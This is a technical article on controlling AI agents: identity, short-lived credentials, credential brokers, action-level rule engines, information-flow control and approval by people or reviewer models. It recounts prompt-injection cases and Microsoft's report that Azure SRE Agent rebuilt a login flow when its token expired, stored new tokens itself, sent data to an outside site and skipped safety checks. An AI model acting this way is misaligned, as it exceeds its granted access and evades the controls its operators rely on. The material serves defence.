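Package downloads need similar care, because agents have used OpenAI's package server as a message board. A company could run its own package server, offer only approved packages and refuse uploads from agents. An agent could still put data in the text of a download request, but the data would go to the company's server rather than a stranger's.

Such a short list is too restrictive for some tasks. An agent that researches suppliers on the web has to visit sites nobody approved in advance, and it may also need confidential prices to compare the suppliers' offers. Wang and Zheng suggest dividing such work into stages with different sandboxes. One stage could read web pages without access to the price files, and another could compare the results with those files but have no network access. Sandlock connects the stages through a pipe, a one-way channel that passes the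 output of one program to the next.

A malicious web page could then distort the comparison, but the stage that reads the prices would have no direct way to send them out. This protection lasts only while the confidential data stays in the second stage. If the agent must then email a supplier about its price, somebody has to decide which results it may send, because a list of approved addresses only limits who receives them.

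## Give the agent an identity and short-lived credentials

If a token worked only for the parser's repository, the agent could not use it to publish the source code in another project. Before issuing such a token, the company has to establish which agent is asking, who it is working for and what the task requires.

Many agent tools use cruder credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program limited access to a service. Anyone who copies a static key can use it, typically until someone cancels it. Ganesan also describes a 2025 incident in which an agent read a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository, then copied the contents of private repositories into a public pull request. The agent's single token covered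 every repository the user could reach.

### Three ways to identify an agent

The simplest option is to let the agent use the developer's token. This takes almost no set-up, but the code-hosting service logs the agent's actions as the developer's, so nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. Giving the agent a separate token under the developer's account makes it easier to revoke the agent's access without affecting the developer's, but the service still treats both as one principal.

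A service account separates the agent from the developer, but the log no longer shows who asked for the work. If the agent has its own identity and acts for a named user, the service can record both the agent and the user.

| Identity the agent uses | What the service's log shows | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | The developer opened a draft pull request | The developer's token, which may interrupt the developer's own work |
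| A service account | The service account opened a draft pull request | The account, which stops the agent for everyone |
| Its own, acting for the developer | The coding agent opened a draft pull request for the developer | One task's token, one developer's delegation or the whole agent |

A service should check the rights of both the agent and the user, as well as recording their names. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires services to consider both when deciding on a request. It applies existing standards to agents and is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. The safest rule is to allow an action only if the user may take it, the agent may take it and the task covers it. For example, the agent couldn't merge code even if the developer had permission to, and a shared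 agent couldn't open the director's files for a junior employee.

Products can mix these choices. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating and fixing problems in cloud systems, gets its own identity when a customer creates it. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the customer also picks a permission level. At the "Reader" level, the agent can diagnose problems but must ask for temporary rights on a user's behalf before changing anything. At the "Privileged" level, the agent's own identity has standing rights to make changes, like a service account.

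Some agents, such as one that checks for outdated packages every night, act on their own behalf rather than for a user, so the company needs to record separately who is responsible for them.

### How a program proves its identity

An agent with its own identity needs a way to prove it. A stored password would give attackers one more secret to steal. Workload identity avoids this by giving a running program a verifiable, short-lived credential based on evidence about where and how it is running.

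SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used standard for giving programs identities and short-lived credentials. Each program gets an identifier made up of a trust domain, such as the company, and a path that names the program. When the program starts, a separate component gathers evidence about it, which may include the machine it is on and the software it was built from. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the component issues a credential, often a certificate with a newly created private key. The component replaces the credential before it expires and can check the evidence again each time.

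The private key matters because a stolen certificate can't be used without it, whereas many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) argues that SPIFFE identifies only the running program. It proposes that an agent's identity include separate signatures for its developer, its code, the organisation operating it and the setting it runs in. An attacker who took over the operator's systems then couldn't pass off different code as the original developer's. But a company using SPIFFE can already check a program's code before issuing a credential, so the extra signatures would mainly help outsiders who can't see those checks. *InterSAGE* is a position paper and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests for later.

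Workload identity systems suit servers, where the company controls what starts and can describe it in advance, but Ganesan says they fit developers' laptops poorly. A laptop runs many programs under the developer's account, so the account alone doesn't identify the agent. According to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), an editor of the Kasselman draft suggested using evidence from device management software, which many companies already install on employees' computers.

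### OAuth and token exchange

A workload identity proves which agent is making a request, while OAuth 2.0 lets a user authorise what that agent can do. Usually, the agent sends the developer to an authorisation server, where the developer logs in and approves specific access. The server gives the agent a one-time code. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token, so it never needs the developer's password.

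Access tokens are often signed sets of statements, called claims. The subject is the person the agent is working for, the audience is the service that should accept the token, and the scope lists what the token allows. Other claims identify the agent and give the token's expiry time.

OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another with a different audience, scope or lifetime. The program can present one token for the subject (here, the developer) and a second for the actor (the agent). If the new token names both, the service can see that the agent is acting for the developer. The standard also permits tokens that name only the subject, which makes the agent look like the developer. A company that adopts token exchange therefore still has to decide whether its tokens should name the agent as well as the developer.

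The code-hosting service belongs to another company and has its own authorisation server, which issues its access tokens. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) lets the agent get a token through the identity provider, the system that employees already use to log in. The agent sends the identity provider proof of the developer's login. The identity provider applies the employer's policy and returns a signed grant, which the agent exchanges for an access token at the code-hosting service's authorisation server.

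With ID-JAG, the developer doesn't have to log in again for each service, and the company decides centrally which services an agent may reach. Ganesan reports that identity providers have adopted it for agents and that MCP uses it for company-managed access. But ID-JAG depends on the user's login and carries no evidence about how the agent stores its keys or what environment it runs in.

### The parser bug as a sequence of tokens

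OpenAI suggests creating a task token tied to both the running agent and the person who started the task, then exchanging it for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. The table combines this idea with workload identity and ID-JAG. The lifetimes are examples, and "actor" means the agent, regardless of which token claim identifies it.

| Token | Subject | Actor | Audience | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
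| Login token | Developer | None | Harness | Proves the login only | 1 hour |
| Workload credential | Coding agent | None | Company's identity provider | Proves the agent's identity only | 1 hour |
| Task token | Developer | Coding agent | Company's identity provider | Read the parser repository, write to one branch, open a draft pull request | 2 hours |
| ID-JAG grant | Developer | Coding agent | Code-hosting service's authorisation server | The rights needed for the next step | 5 minutes |
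| First access token | Developer | Coding agent | Code-hosting service | Read the parser repository | 10 minutes |
| Second access token | Developer | Coding agent | Code-hosting service | Write to one branch, open a draft pull request | 5 minutes |

The harness starts with the developer's login token and its own workload credential, and the identity provider uses both to create the task token. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the request "fix this parser bug" into a list of rights, but they leave that step out of their draft. A company could begin with a template that gives every coding task the same three rights in one repository.

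The harness then requests a grant for reading the code and exchanges it for the first access token. The second access token requires a new grant, which the harness requests only when the fix is ready. ID-JAG uses the developer's login token as its subject, so the identity provider in this design would have to check the task token separately before deciding the scope.

If the agent follows the planted instructions in the repository, it can't merge its change or create a public project, because neither access token permits that. It can still disable the security test on its own branch, since writing to that branch is part of the task. The design also needs a code-hosting service with permissions this precise. If one permission covers both proposing and merging changes, token exchange can't separate them.

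Someone who stole the second access token could use it for at most five minutes, and only on one branch. The task token is more valuable to a thief because it can be exchanged for new access tokens for two hours. The identity provider should therefore require the requester to prove that it holds the agent's private key at every exchange. These limits don't slow down the legitimate agent, which can do a lot of damage within its scope in five minutes.

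### When one agent delegates to another

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that passes part of its work to a ticketing agent. For the parser bug, the ticketing agent might comment on the bug's ticket that a fix is ready for review. It needs write access to that ticket but doesn't need to see the source code.

If the coding agent handed over its own token, the ticketing agent would get access to the repository, and the logs would record its actions as the coding agent's. Token exchange avoids both problems. The coding agent obtains a token that is valid only for calling the ticketing agent. The ticketing agent exchanges this for a token addressed to the ticket system, perhaps valid for two minutes and only for commenting on that ticket. The new token names the developer as the subject and the ticketing agent as the actor, and it can list the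 coding agent as an earlier actor.

Rights should shrink at each step, which researchers call attenuation. But the coding agent's access tokens don't cover tickets, so the ticketing agent's rights can't be a reduced version of those tokens. The right to comment has to come from the task token, so the company would need to include it at the start or ask the developer to approve it later. The coding agent never needs its own token for the ticket system.

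OAuth doesn't guarantee that rights shrink, because RFC 8693 lets the authorisation server decide what each new token allows. A badly configured server can issue a token with broader rights. Under the standard, services must also base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. The ticket system can log that the request came through the coding agent, but a company that wants to refuse requests from certain chains of actors has to add its own rule.

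Ibrahim and Li also criticise OAuth tokens for being fixed once issued. A long chain needs several nested tokens, and none of them changes if the developer cancels the task or the agent moves to a less secure computer. This criticism is strongest for tokens that a service checks on its own. OAuth also allows tokens that the service has to check with the authorisation server, which can report that a token is no longer valid. That works for cancellation, though it requires an extra request, but somebody still has to make sure that cancelling the first agent's access also cancels any access it passed on. Zou and colleagues list the lack of this cascading revocation and the lack of a limit on chain length among the structural causes of delegation abuse.

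Ibrahim and Li propose keeping delegations in a central graph of relationships between users, agents and resources. The system checks the graph whenever an agent requests access and allows the action only if the company's existing rules and a current delegation both permit it. A delegation can include conditions, such as letting an email agent read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. Removing a delegation would take effect at the next request, without waiting for a token to expire. But every service has to check the graph, which is much easier to arrange within one company than across several. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic sets of permissions, but they haven't shown how it performs with real agents.

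### Why a narrow token can still leak

A token with the right scope is still at risk if the agent's commands can read it. Li and colleagues tested this with environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include access keys. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked a real model to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent also read the secret in every run, but masked it before printing.

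Kasselman and colleagues say that the model must never have access to credentials. Keeping them out of the prompt isn't enough. If a tool holds a token in its own process, a command that the agent runs under the same user account, or a malicious package that it installs, may be able to retrieve the token. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. The malicious versions also used AI tools already installed on those computers to search for secrets.

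A credential broker is a trusted service that holds secrets for the agent, which never sees them. Some brokers give the agent temporary substitutes. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a design in which these substitutes expire within seconds or minutes and work only with the agent's private key, so a thief who copies one to another computer can't use it. Malicious code running alongside the agent might still be able to use both the substitute and the key on the agent's computer. Other brokers avoid this risk by making the authenticated request themselves.

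### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

In August 2026, Microsoft described how mistakes by Azure SRE Agent led the company to adopt a broker that makes requests for the agent. The early version ran the harness, the model's code, the tools and the credentials on one machine. During a test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens in its own files, including one that could be used to obtain more.

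No attacker was involved, and the usual precautions of a short-lived token and human involvement didn't help. The token's expiry prompted the agent to look for another, and the researcher completed the login that the agent requested.

In another case, the agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test image to a free text-recognition website. It also found a credential in a customer's repository, repeated it in its report, and then stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it.

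Microsoft now keeps the agent's reasoning and harness in a trusted environment, and runs the code that the model writes in a separate microVM. Standard tools such as Git still ask for a credential in the usual way, but they receive a handle, a meaningless string that has no value outside Microsoft's proxy. When Git sends a request to GitHub, the proxy checks the handle before replacing it with a real, short-lived credential. Each handle has four limits:

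- It works only during the tool call that requested it.
- It works only for the approved destination, such as one repository.
- It permits only the approved operation, such as pushing to one branch.
- It works once.

The real credential never enters the microVM, so neither the agent nor a malicious package can copy it from there. The code in the microVM has no access to the system that issues new credentials, even if a handle expires.

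Handles protect only the credentials the company issues. They wouldn't have stopped the Cowork leak on their own, because the attacker supplied a key along with the instructions. To prevent that, the proxy also has to reject requests that carry a credential the company didn't issue.

Microsoft's *Security overview* of the product describes a slightly different arrangement, in which a separate service gives a short-lived token to the process that runs a tool. Tokens for the agent's own identity last about an hour. The overview calls credential theft "structurally impossible", which seems too strong if a usable token reaches that process. Other code could read the token if the sandbox doesn't separate the tools well enough, and that separation failed in the test by Li and colleagues. The rule in Microsoft's August account, that real credentials never enter the sandbox, has fewer ways to fail.

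Brokers also can't remove secrets from the data an agent legitimately reads. A permitted command may return a password, as happened with the customer's repository. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the output reaches the model, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises.

Several people may share one Azure SRE Agent, so Microsoft uses each user's role to determine which tools the agent has, which notes it can read or change, and which credentials the proxy will supply. These settings may reduce the user's authority but never increase it. Without these limits, someone with few rights could leave an instruction in the agent's shared memory for an administrator's session to carry out.

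In one of Microsoft's incidents, an agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which shuts it down and releases its resources. A logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which doing so had been safe. The agent had the authority to deallocate the machine, and its credentials were neither stolen nor excessive, so preventing this kind of mistake requires a check on the individual action.

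Microsoft's account is more useful for learning how credentials leak than for judging whether the new design works, because the company doesn't report how often the new controls have failed or describe any independent test. It does acknowledge recent gaps, including an action it had blocked in one tool that the agent could still carry out another way.

### Hardware-bound keys

A laptop may have no separate trusted environment to hold the agent's credentials. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, would keep them in the laptop's security hardware. The idea comes from passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key pair for each website. The private key stays on the user's device, often in a secure chip, and the browser ensures that it works only for its own site. A passkey normally needs a person to touch a sensor or take a similar step at each login, which doesn't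 suit an agent working alone.

In Ganesan's design, a background program called the authenticator creates a separate hardware-protected key for each agent at each service. The developer uses an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

When the agent tries to push its fix, the code-hosting service sends a random, single-use challenge. The harness supplies the service's address, taken from the live connection, so the model can't redirect the request to a lookalike site. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the challenge together with the address, the action and a counter that increases each time. The service verifies all of this before issuing a short-lived access token tied to the same key. For a high-risk action, the developer must also approve that specific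 action, possibly on a phone.

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the request and that the action passed the authenticator's check against the mandate. It can also come with evidence of how well the hardware protects the key. On a laptop, that evidence typically covers the key but not the software around it. Some cloud servers can also prove which code is running.

None of this proves why the agent made the request. If planted text persuades the agent to disable the security test and push that change to the permitted branch, the signature is as valid as it would be for a legitimate fix. Proof of which code is running wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the harness is unchanged and only the model's input differs. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker who controls such text can still misuse any service the mandate permits. Fresh approval helps if the developer can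 see what is wrong, but a request to "push to the parser branch" may look normal.

The hardware also can't verify that a signature request comes from the right program. The authenticator refuses programs that it didn't start, directly or through the agent, but Ganesan notes that some operating systems can't reliably establish how a program was started. A malicious package run by the agent might pass the check as one of the agent's own processes. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full implementation, and the security analysis is an informal argument.

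### Standards still in progress

In February 2026, NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on many of the problems that companies now have to solve for themselves:

- Should an agent's identity be fixed or last for one task, and should it depend on particular hardware or software?
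- What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should a company issue, replace and revoke its keys?
- How can a company apply least privilege when it can't predict everything an agent will need to do?
- How can an agent prove that it has authority for an action, and convey what it intends?
- How can logs link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation in a way that nobody can later alter or deny?
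- Which controls prevent prompt injection, and which limit the damage afterwards?

The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and initially excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. Booth and colleagues are considering standards including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, and plan to write a practical guide with working examples built from commercial products.

That guide is still some way off. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a draft project description among the planning steps still to come. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 2026 talk by one of the concept paper's writers, reports more than 600 formal responses but still calls the project "planned".

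The IETF is further along, but it has no finished standard either. Kasselman and colleagues published the first version of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth in March 2026. By July, its six editors included employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and several security companies. They argue that agents are software and that most of what agents need already exists.

At a June meeting of WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, participants broadly supported the work. One complained that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear what workload identity and OAuth should each do. Others asked for better coverage of chains of agents and for specific examples of delegation.

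WIMSE has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The IETF's page for the original therefore marks it as expired, and OpenAI's August description of it as an active individual draft is out of date. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, which may still change considerably.

In September, contributors to the IETF's WIMSE mailing list were still discussing new proposals for narrowing rights along a chain of agents and debating how to tie an OAuth authorisation to the exact arguments of a tool call. In the parser example, a token might allow the ticketing agent to comment on one ticket, but it wouldn't normally control what the agent writes there.

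## Decide which actions may proceed

A token that lets an agent call the payment service doesn't normally control whom the agent pays or how much, and neither does a sandbox that permits the service's address. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that the recipient, the amount and the type of record are in the body of a request, which rules about network routes never examine.

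A company therefore needs to check individual actions before they take effect. It can write rules about the agent's calls, restrict what untrusted data may influence, or require approval from a person or another model. Each of these methods blocks or delays some legitimate work.

### Rules about the current call and earlier ones

The simplest rules check a call's parameters, the values the agent supplies with it. A company might refuse any payment above $5,000 or any email to an outside address. Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for writing such rules, evaluates each request on its own, so the same request always gets the same answer. This makes the rules easy to audit.

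Many sensible limits depend on what the agent has already done. A $5,000 limit applied to each payment separately would allow three payments of $4,000. In the Azure incident, an agent shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five safety checks. A rule based only on the shutdown request could not have detected the two missing checks.

In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions about earlier calls. The rule engine records a "request" event when it authorises a call, a "response" event when the tool succeeds, and an "error" event when the engine refuses the call or the tool fails. Later rules can search these events.

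Suppose the invoice agent has two tools. One, `match_order`, compares an invoice with the company's purchase orders and returns the supplier's registered account and the agreed amount. The other, `pay_invoice`, makes the payment. A Dogwood rule for the second tool could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Finance___pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
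  AgentCore::Action::"Finance___match_order"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoice: context.input.invoice,
    output.matched: true,
    output.account: context.input.account,
    output.amount: context.input.amount
  }
}
when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

The `when temporal` block requires a successful match for the same invoice within the past hour. The account and amount in the payment call must equal the ones that `match_order` returned. The last line limits the size of a single payment. The engine refuses anything that no rule permits, so the company also needs a rule that allows the agent to call `match_order`.

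| What the agent does | Decision |
|---|---|
| Pays an invoice without matching it first | Refused |
| Matches an invoice and pays the returned account and amount | Allowed |
| Matches an invoice, then pays a different account named in an email | Refused |
| Tries to pay for a renewal that no purchase order covers | Refused |
| Matches an invoice for $8,000 and tries to pay it | Refused |
| Matches an invoice and pays it twice within the hour | Allowed both times |

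The rule stops the unauthorised renewal because it requires every payment to have a purchase order that somebody issued. It would not stop the renewal if the agent could create purchase orders itself, or if a standing order already covered the subscription.

The last row describes a flaw in the rule. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a pattern for single-use approvals. The pattern permits a transfer only if no other transfer has finished since the latest approval. An agent that submits two payments at once could get both through, because neither has finished when the engine checks the other.

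InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same problem with a spending limit. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no responses have come back yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. For the invoice agent, a second rule could count payment requests for each invoice and refuse any after the first. But then a payment that fails for a technical reason can't be retried until the time window ends or someone intervenes.

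### Limits of history rules

A chain of rules could have stopped the Azure agent from shutting down the machine. Each rule would permit one step only after the previous check had passed, and the last would permit the shutdown only after the fifth check had passed. When the logging service failed after the third check, the engine would have refused the shutdown, and the machine would have kept running until someone fixed the problem.

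The company would need a chain because, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each rule can contain at most three conditions about earlier events. Each condition can cover only the previous 24 hours, so a monthly budget has to be enforced elsewhere, preferably by the payment service.

History also covers only one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, so these limits are not a security control against a determined caller. The identifier should come from software that the agent can't alter. Even then, a user who opens several sessions gets a separate allowance in each one. Changing a history rule ends all open sessions, and new sessions start with empty histories.

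### Strands Box

Dogwood first worked in AWS's cloud gateway for agents. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that applies Dogwood on a developer's computer. Strands Box is a developer preview for Macs with Apple processors, with Linux support planned. It confines the agent with macOS's Seatbelt, then routes the agent's actions through one of four checkpoints: an interpreter for shell commands, an interpreter for Python code, a checkpoint for calls to MCP servers, and one for network requests.

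All four checkpoints use the same rule engine and write to the same history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent reads a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. This addresses the weakness Li and colleagues found in three coding agents, where a limit on one tool did not apply to another.

AWS gives examples such as limiting a payment service to $100 a day, or allowing three Slack posts in ten minutes. A fourth post within that time gets an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can respond by waiting. Another rule lets the agent upload code only after the tests pass. In the parser bug example, the agent could get around this rule by following the planted instruction, disabling the security test and then passing the remaining tests. The rule works only if the agent can't edit the tests it has to pass.

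If a Strands Box user grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system enforces that grant, but reads and writes don't pass through the rule engine or appear in its history. A rule about customer data therefore won't apply to that file. For the rule to apply, the user has to leave the file off the direct-access list and make the agent reach it through the interpreters.

The interpreters and the software that intercepts traffic also add a lot of code. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, acknowledges that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the rules. AWS wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it with fuzzing.

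### Writing the rules and living with refusals

Brooker concedes that Dogwood can look hard to read and write, but AWS expects coding agents to do much of the rule-writing. Its Greenlight service, in preview since December 2026, uses a language model to draft rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

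Greenlight then applies automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to cover every possible case instead of testing a sample. It flags conflicting rules and finds routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. These checks can't detect a rule that is consistent but permits something the company doesn't want, so a person still has to approve the result.

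Rules that depend on earlier events may also get less of this checking. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on such conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AWS offers a log-only mode that records what a rule would have allowed or blocked without enforcing it, so a company can at least measure how much ordinary work the rule would block.

Some researchers want software to derive the rules from each task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent designs, describes Conseca, which does this using only context that somebody has designated as trusted. Planted text could otherwise influence the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the user gives a follow-up task after the agent has read untrusted text. Clearing the agent's context before deriving new rules is safe, but the agent then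 loses what it learned from the first task.

Strict rules block useful work mostly when an agent takes an action that nobody expected. The agent may find a sensible way to do its task that nobody listed, and the engine will refuse it. When Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses an action, it also records the action and the names of its parameters so that an administrator can decide whether to allow it in future. It leaves out the parameters' values because nobody has yet decided which of them are sensitive. It keeps one record per type of action rather than one per attempt, since an agent may retry a refused action many times and fill the log.

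Every check also delays the action, and if the checking service fails, a system that blocks actions by default stops the agent's work. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company is running the system in private pilots, acknowledge both problems but don't report measurements. Checking history rules can also take longer as the event log grows.

### Track where data came from

Rules on parameters work best when the acceptable values are known in advance. An agent that handles a sales team's email may have good reason to write to thousands of addresses, and a list of them would soon be out of date. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data with its source, and sometimes with the people who may see it, then limits what that data can influence.

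Zhou and Zhang distinguish between informing a decision and authorising it. An agent can take facts for a report from a retrieved document and the intended recipient's address from a trusted staff directory, but neither source can authorise it to send the report to someone else. Ordinary agents have no mechanism that enforces this distinction.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), enforces it by separating planning from reading. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Maria the document she asked for in yesterday's meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain her address. CaMeL handles the task in four steps:

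1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts Maria's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends one email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and these labels carry over to anything computed from the value.
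3. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name. It has no tools, so it can return a wrong answer but can't take any action.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a security rule. For instance, the rule might require either that the user typed the recipient's address or that the recipient already has permission to read the document.

Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the notes to send the payroll file to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction also chooses the next action. In CaMeL, the instruction can't add a step to the program, which still sends one email. But it might cause the second model to return the payroll file's name and the outside address. The labels then show that the address came from the notes and that its owner isn't permitted to read the payroll file, so the interpreter blocks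 the email or asks the user.

A planted sentence can still cause some harm. If it names a different document that Maria is allowed to read, the agent sends her the wrong attachment without breaking any rule. It can also distort a summary that the agent writes for its own user. The protection depends on accurate labels too. If the document store lists every employee as a permitted reader of the payroll file, the interpreter will let the agent send it to any of them.

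Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat systems. In the first version of their paper, they reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place. In a revised version, they reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The agent with CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. These results come from 2025 models, and better models may write better plans.

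A better planner won't remove this limitation entirely, because some tasks depend on instructions in the data. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner can't write the program before reading the email. The problem is milder in Christodorescu and colleagues' example of issue 745, where a fixed program would read the second, linked issue only if the planner had allowed for the link.

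More recent systems apply parts of the idea without requiring a complete program. ToolFence, one of the designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from. For the invoice agent, such a check could require account numbers to come from the supplier register, not an email. The agent still chooses its own steps, so planted text can still influence which permitted action it takes.

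### Agents that operate a screen

Information-flow control is hard to apply to agents that use a mouse and keyboard. CaMeL assumes tools with meaningful names and parameters, such as one that sends a given file to a given address. These agents instead have tools that click at a position or type text. The same click might open a menu on one page and confirm a payment on another, so a rule about clicks can't allow the first and block the second.

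Planning is also harder because the agent usually has to look at the screen to find out where to click, and a screenshot can mix a website's own buttons with text from strangers. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues tried to solve this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) by having a planner write out every step and branch before the agent looks at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, their design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Text on the screen couldn't add new steps, but a manipulated screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

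For agents in a web browser, it may be better to check the network request that a click produces than the click itself. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which enforces rules on those requests. Posting a comment on issue 745 produces a request that a rule can recognise, however the agent operates the page. The rules rely on information from the website's developers, so a company can't easily cover every site this way. Desktop programs may not produce a suitable request.

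### Approval by a person

A person can judge unusual cases that no rule covers, but only if they pay attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as requests increased. The decline in attention is stronger evidence of carelessness than the approval rate, since most requests may have deserved approval.

The sandbox cut requests by 84%, so someone who used to get 100 a day would now get 16, with most of the routine ones gone. Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude act without individual approval about twice as often as new users, but interrupted it more often while it worked. They seem to supervise the whole task instead of each step. This only works if they notice when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as its commands become more complex or several agents work at once.

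An approval is most useful when it covers one specific action. For the invoice agent, the approval request should show the recipient, the amount and whether the payment creates a new contract. Trusted software should take these details from the agent's call itself, because an agent that has followed planted instructions may describe the payment misleadingly.

The action must also stay the same after the person approves it. Zhou and Zhang note that a recipient's details may change while a message waits to be sent, or the person may withdraw their approval. They describe a design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the approved description.

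Requiring human approval reduces the work an agent gets done, mostly by making it wait. An agent that runs overnight may stop at its first request and do nothing until morning. Approval therefore suits rare actions with serious consequences, such as signing a contract, better than routine ones.

### Approval by another model

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review actions and block those that seem to exceed what the user wanted. Anthropic reports that this reviewer misses about 17% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of benign commands. The number of errors of each kind also depends on how common overeager actions and benign commands are.

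Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 20 are overeager. If Anthropic's rates applied to these agents, the daily results would be:

| | Overeager actions | Benign actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 199,980 |
| Blocked | 16.6 | About 800 |
| Allowed | 3.4 | About 199,180 |

Only about one block in 49 would stop an overeager action. If an employee spent a minute on each block, the reviews would take more than 13 hours a day. Most companies would probably let the agent try another approach, which saves the employee's time but gives an overeager agent another chance to get past the reviewer. Three or four overeager actions would still get through every day, and the harm they could do would depend on the sandbox and the agent's credentials. Anthropic describes the reviewer as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

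The totals of 200,000 and 20 are only an illustration. With 200 overeager actions a day, 34 would get through, and about one block in six would be justified. The error rates could also differ for agents that do other kinds of work.

An attacker could get past the reviewer more often than an overeager agent does, because attackers can adapt to the defence. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded against its main model, Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures, the success rate was 5–6%. These figures don't measure the reviewer, but the reviewer is also a model that reads text an attacker may have influenced.

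### The checks against Anderson's criteria

In their October 2026 audit, Li and colleagues rated published defences on Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor. A selection of their ratings follows:

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to prefer trusted instructions | Partly | No | No |
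| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow control | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A formal rule engine outside the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox on the host computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A prompt rule such as "never pay a new supplier" relies on the model to enforce it, so a company shouldn't count it as a limit on what the agent can do. It can still be worth adding to reduce ordinary mistakes, because it takes almost no effort and blocks little legitimate work.

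The ratings for external defences apply to designs rather than products. Li and colleagues' own experiments showed that a check outside the model is unavoidable only on the paths it covers. Strands Box would probably score well on the first two criteria for actions that pass through its checkpoints. It would do worse on files with direct grants, because access to them doesn't go through the rule engine. Its large amount of trusted code also makes it harder to verify.

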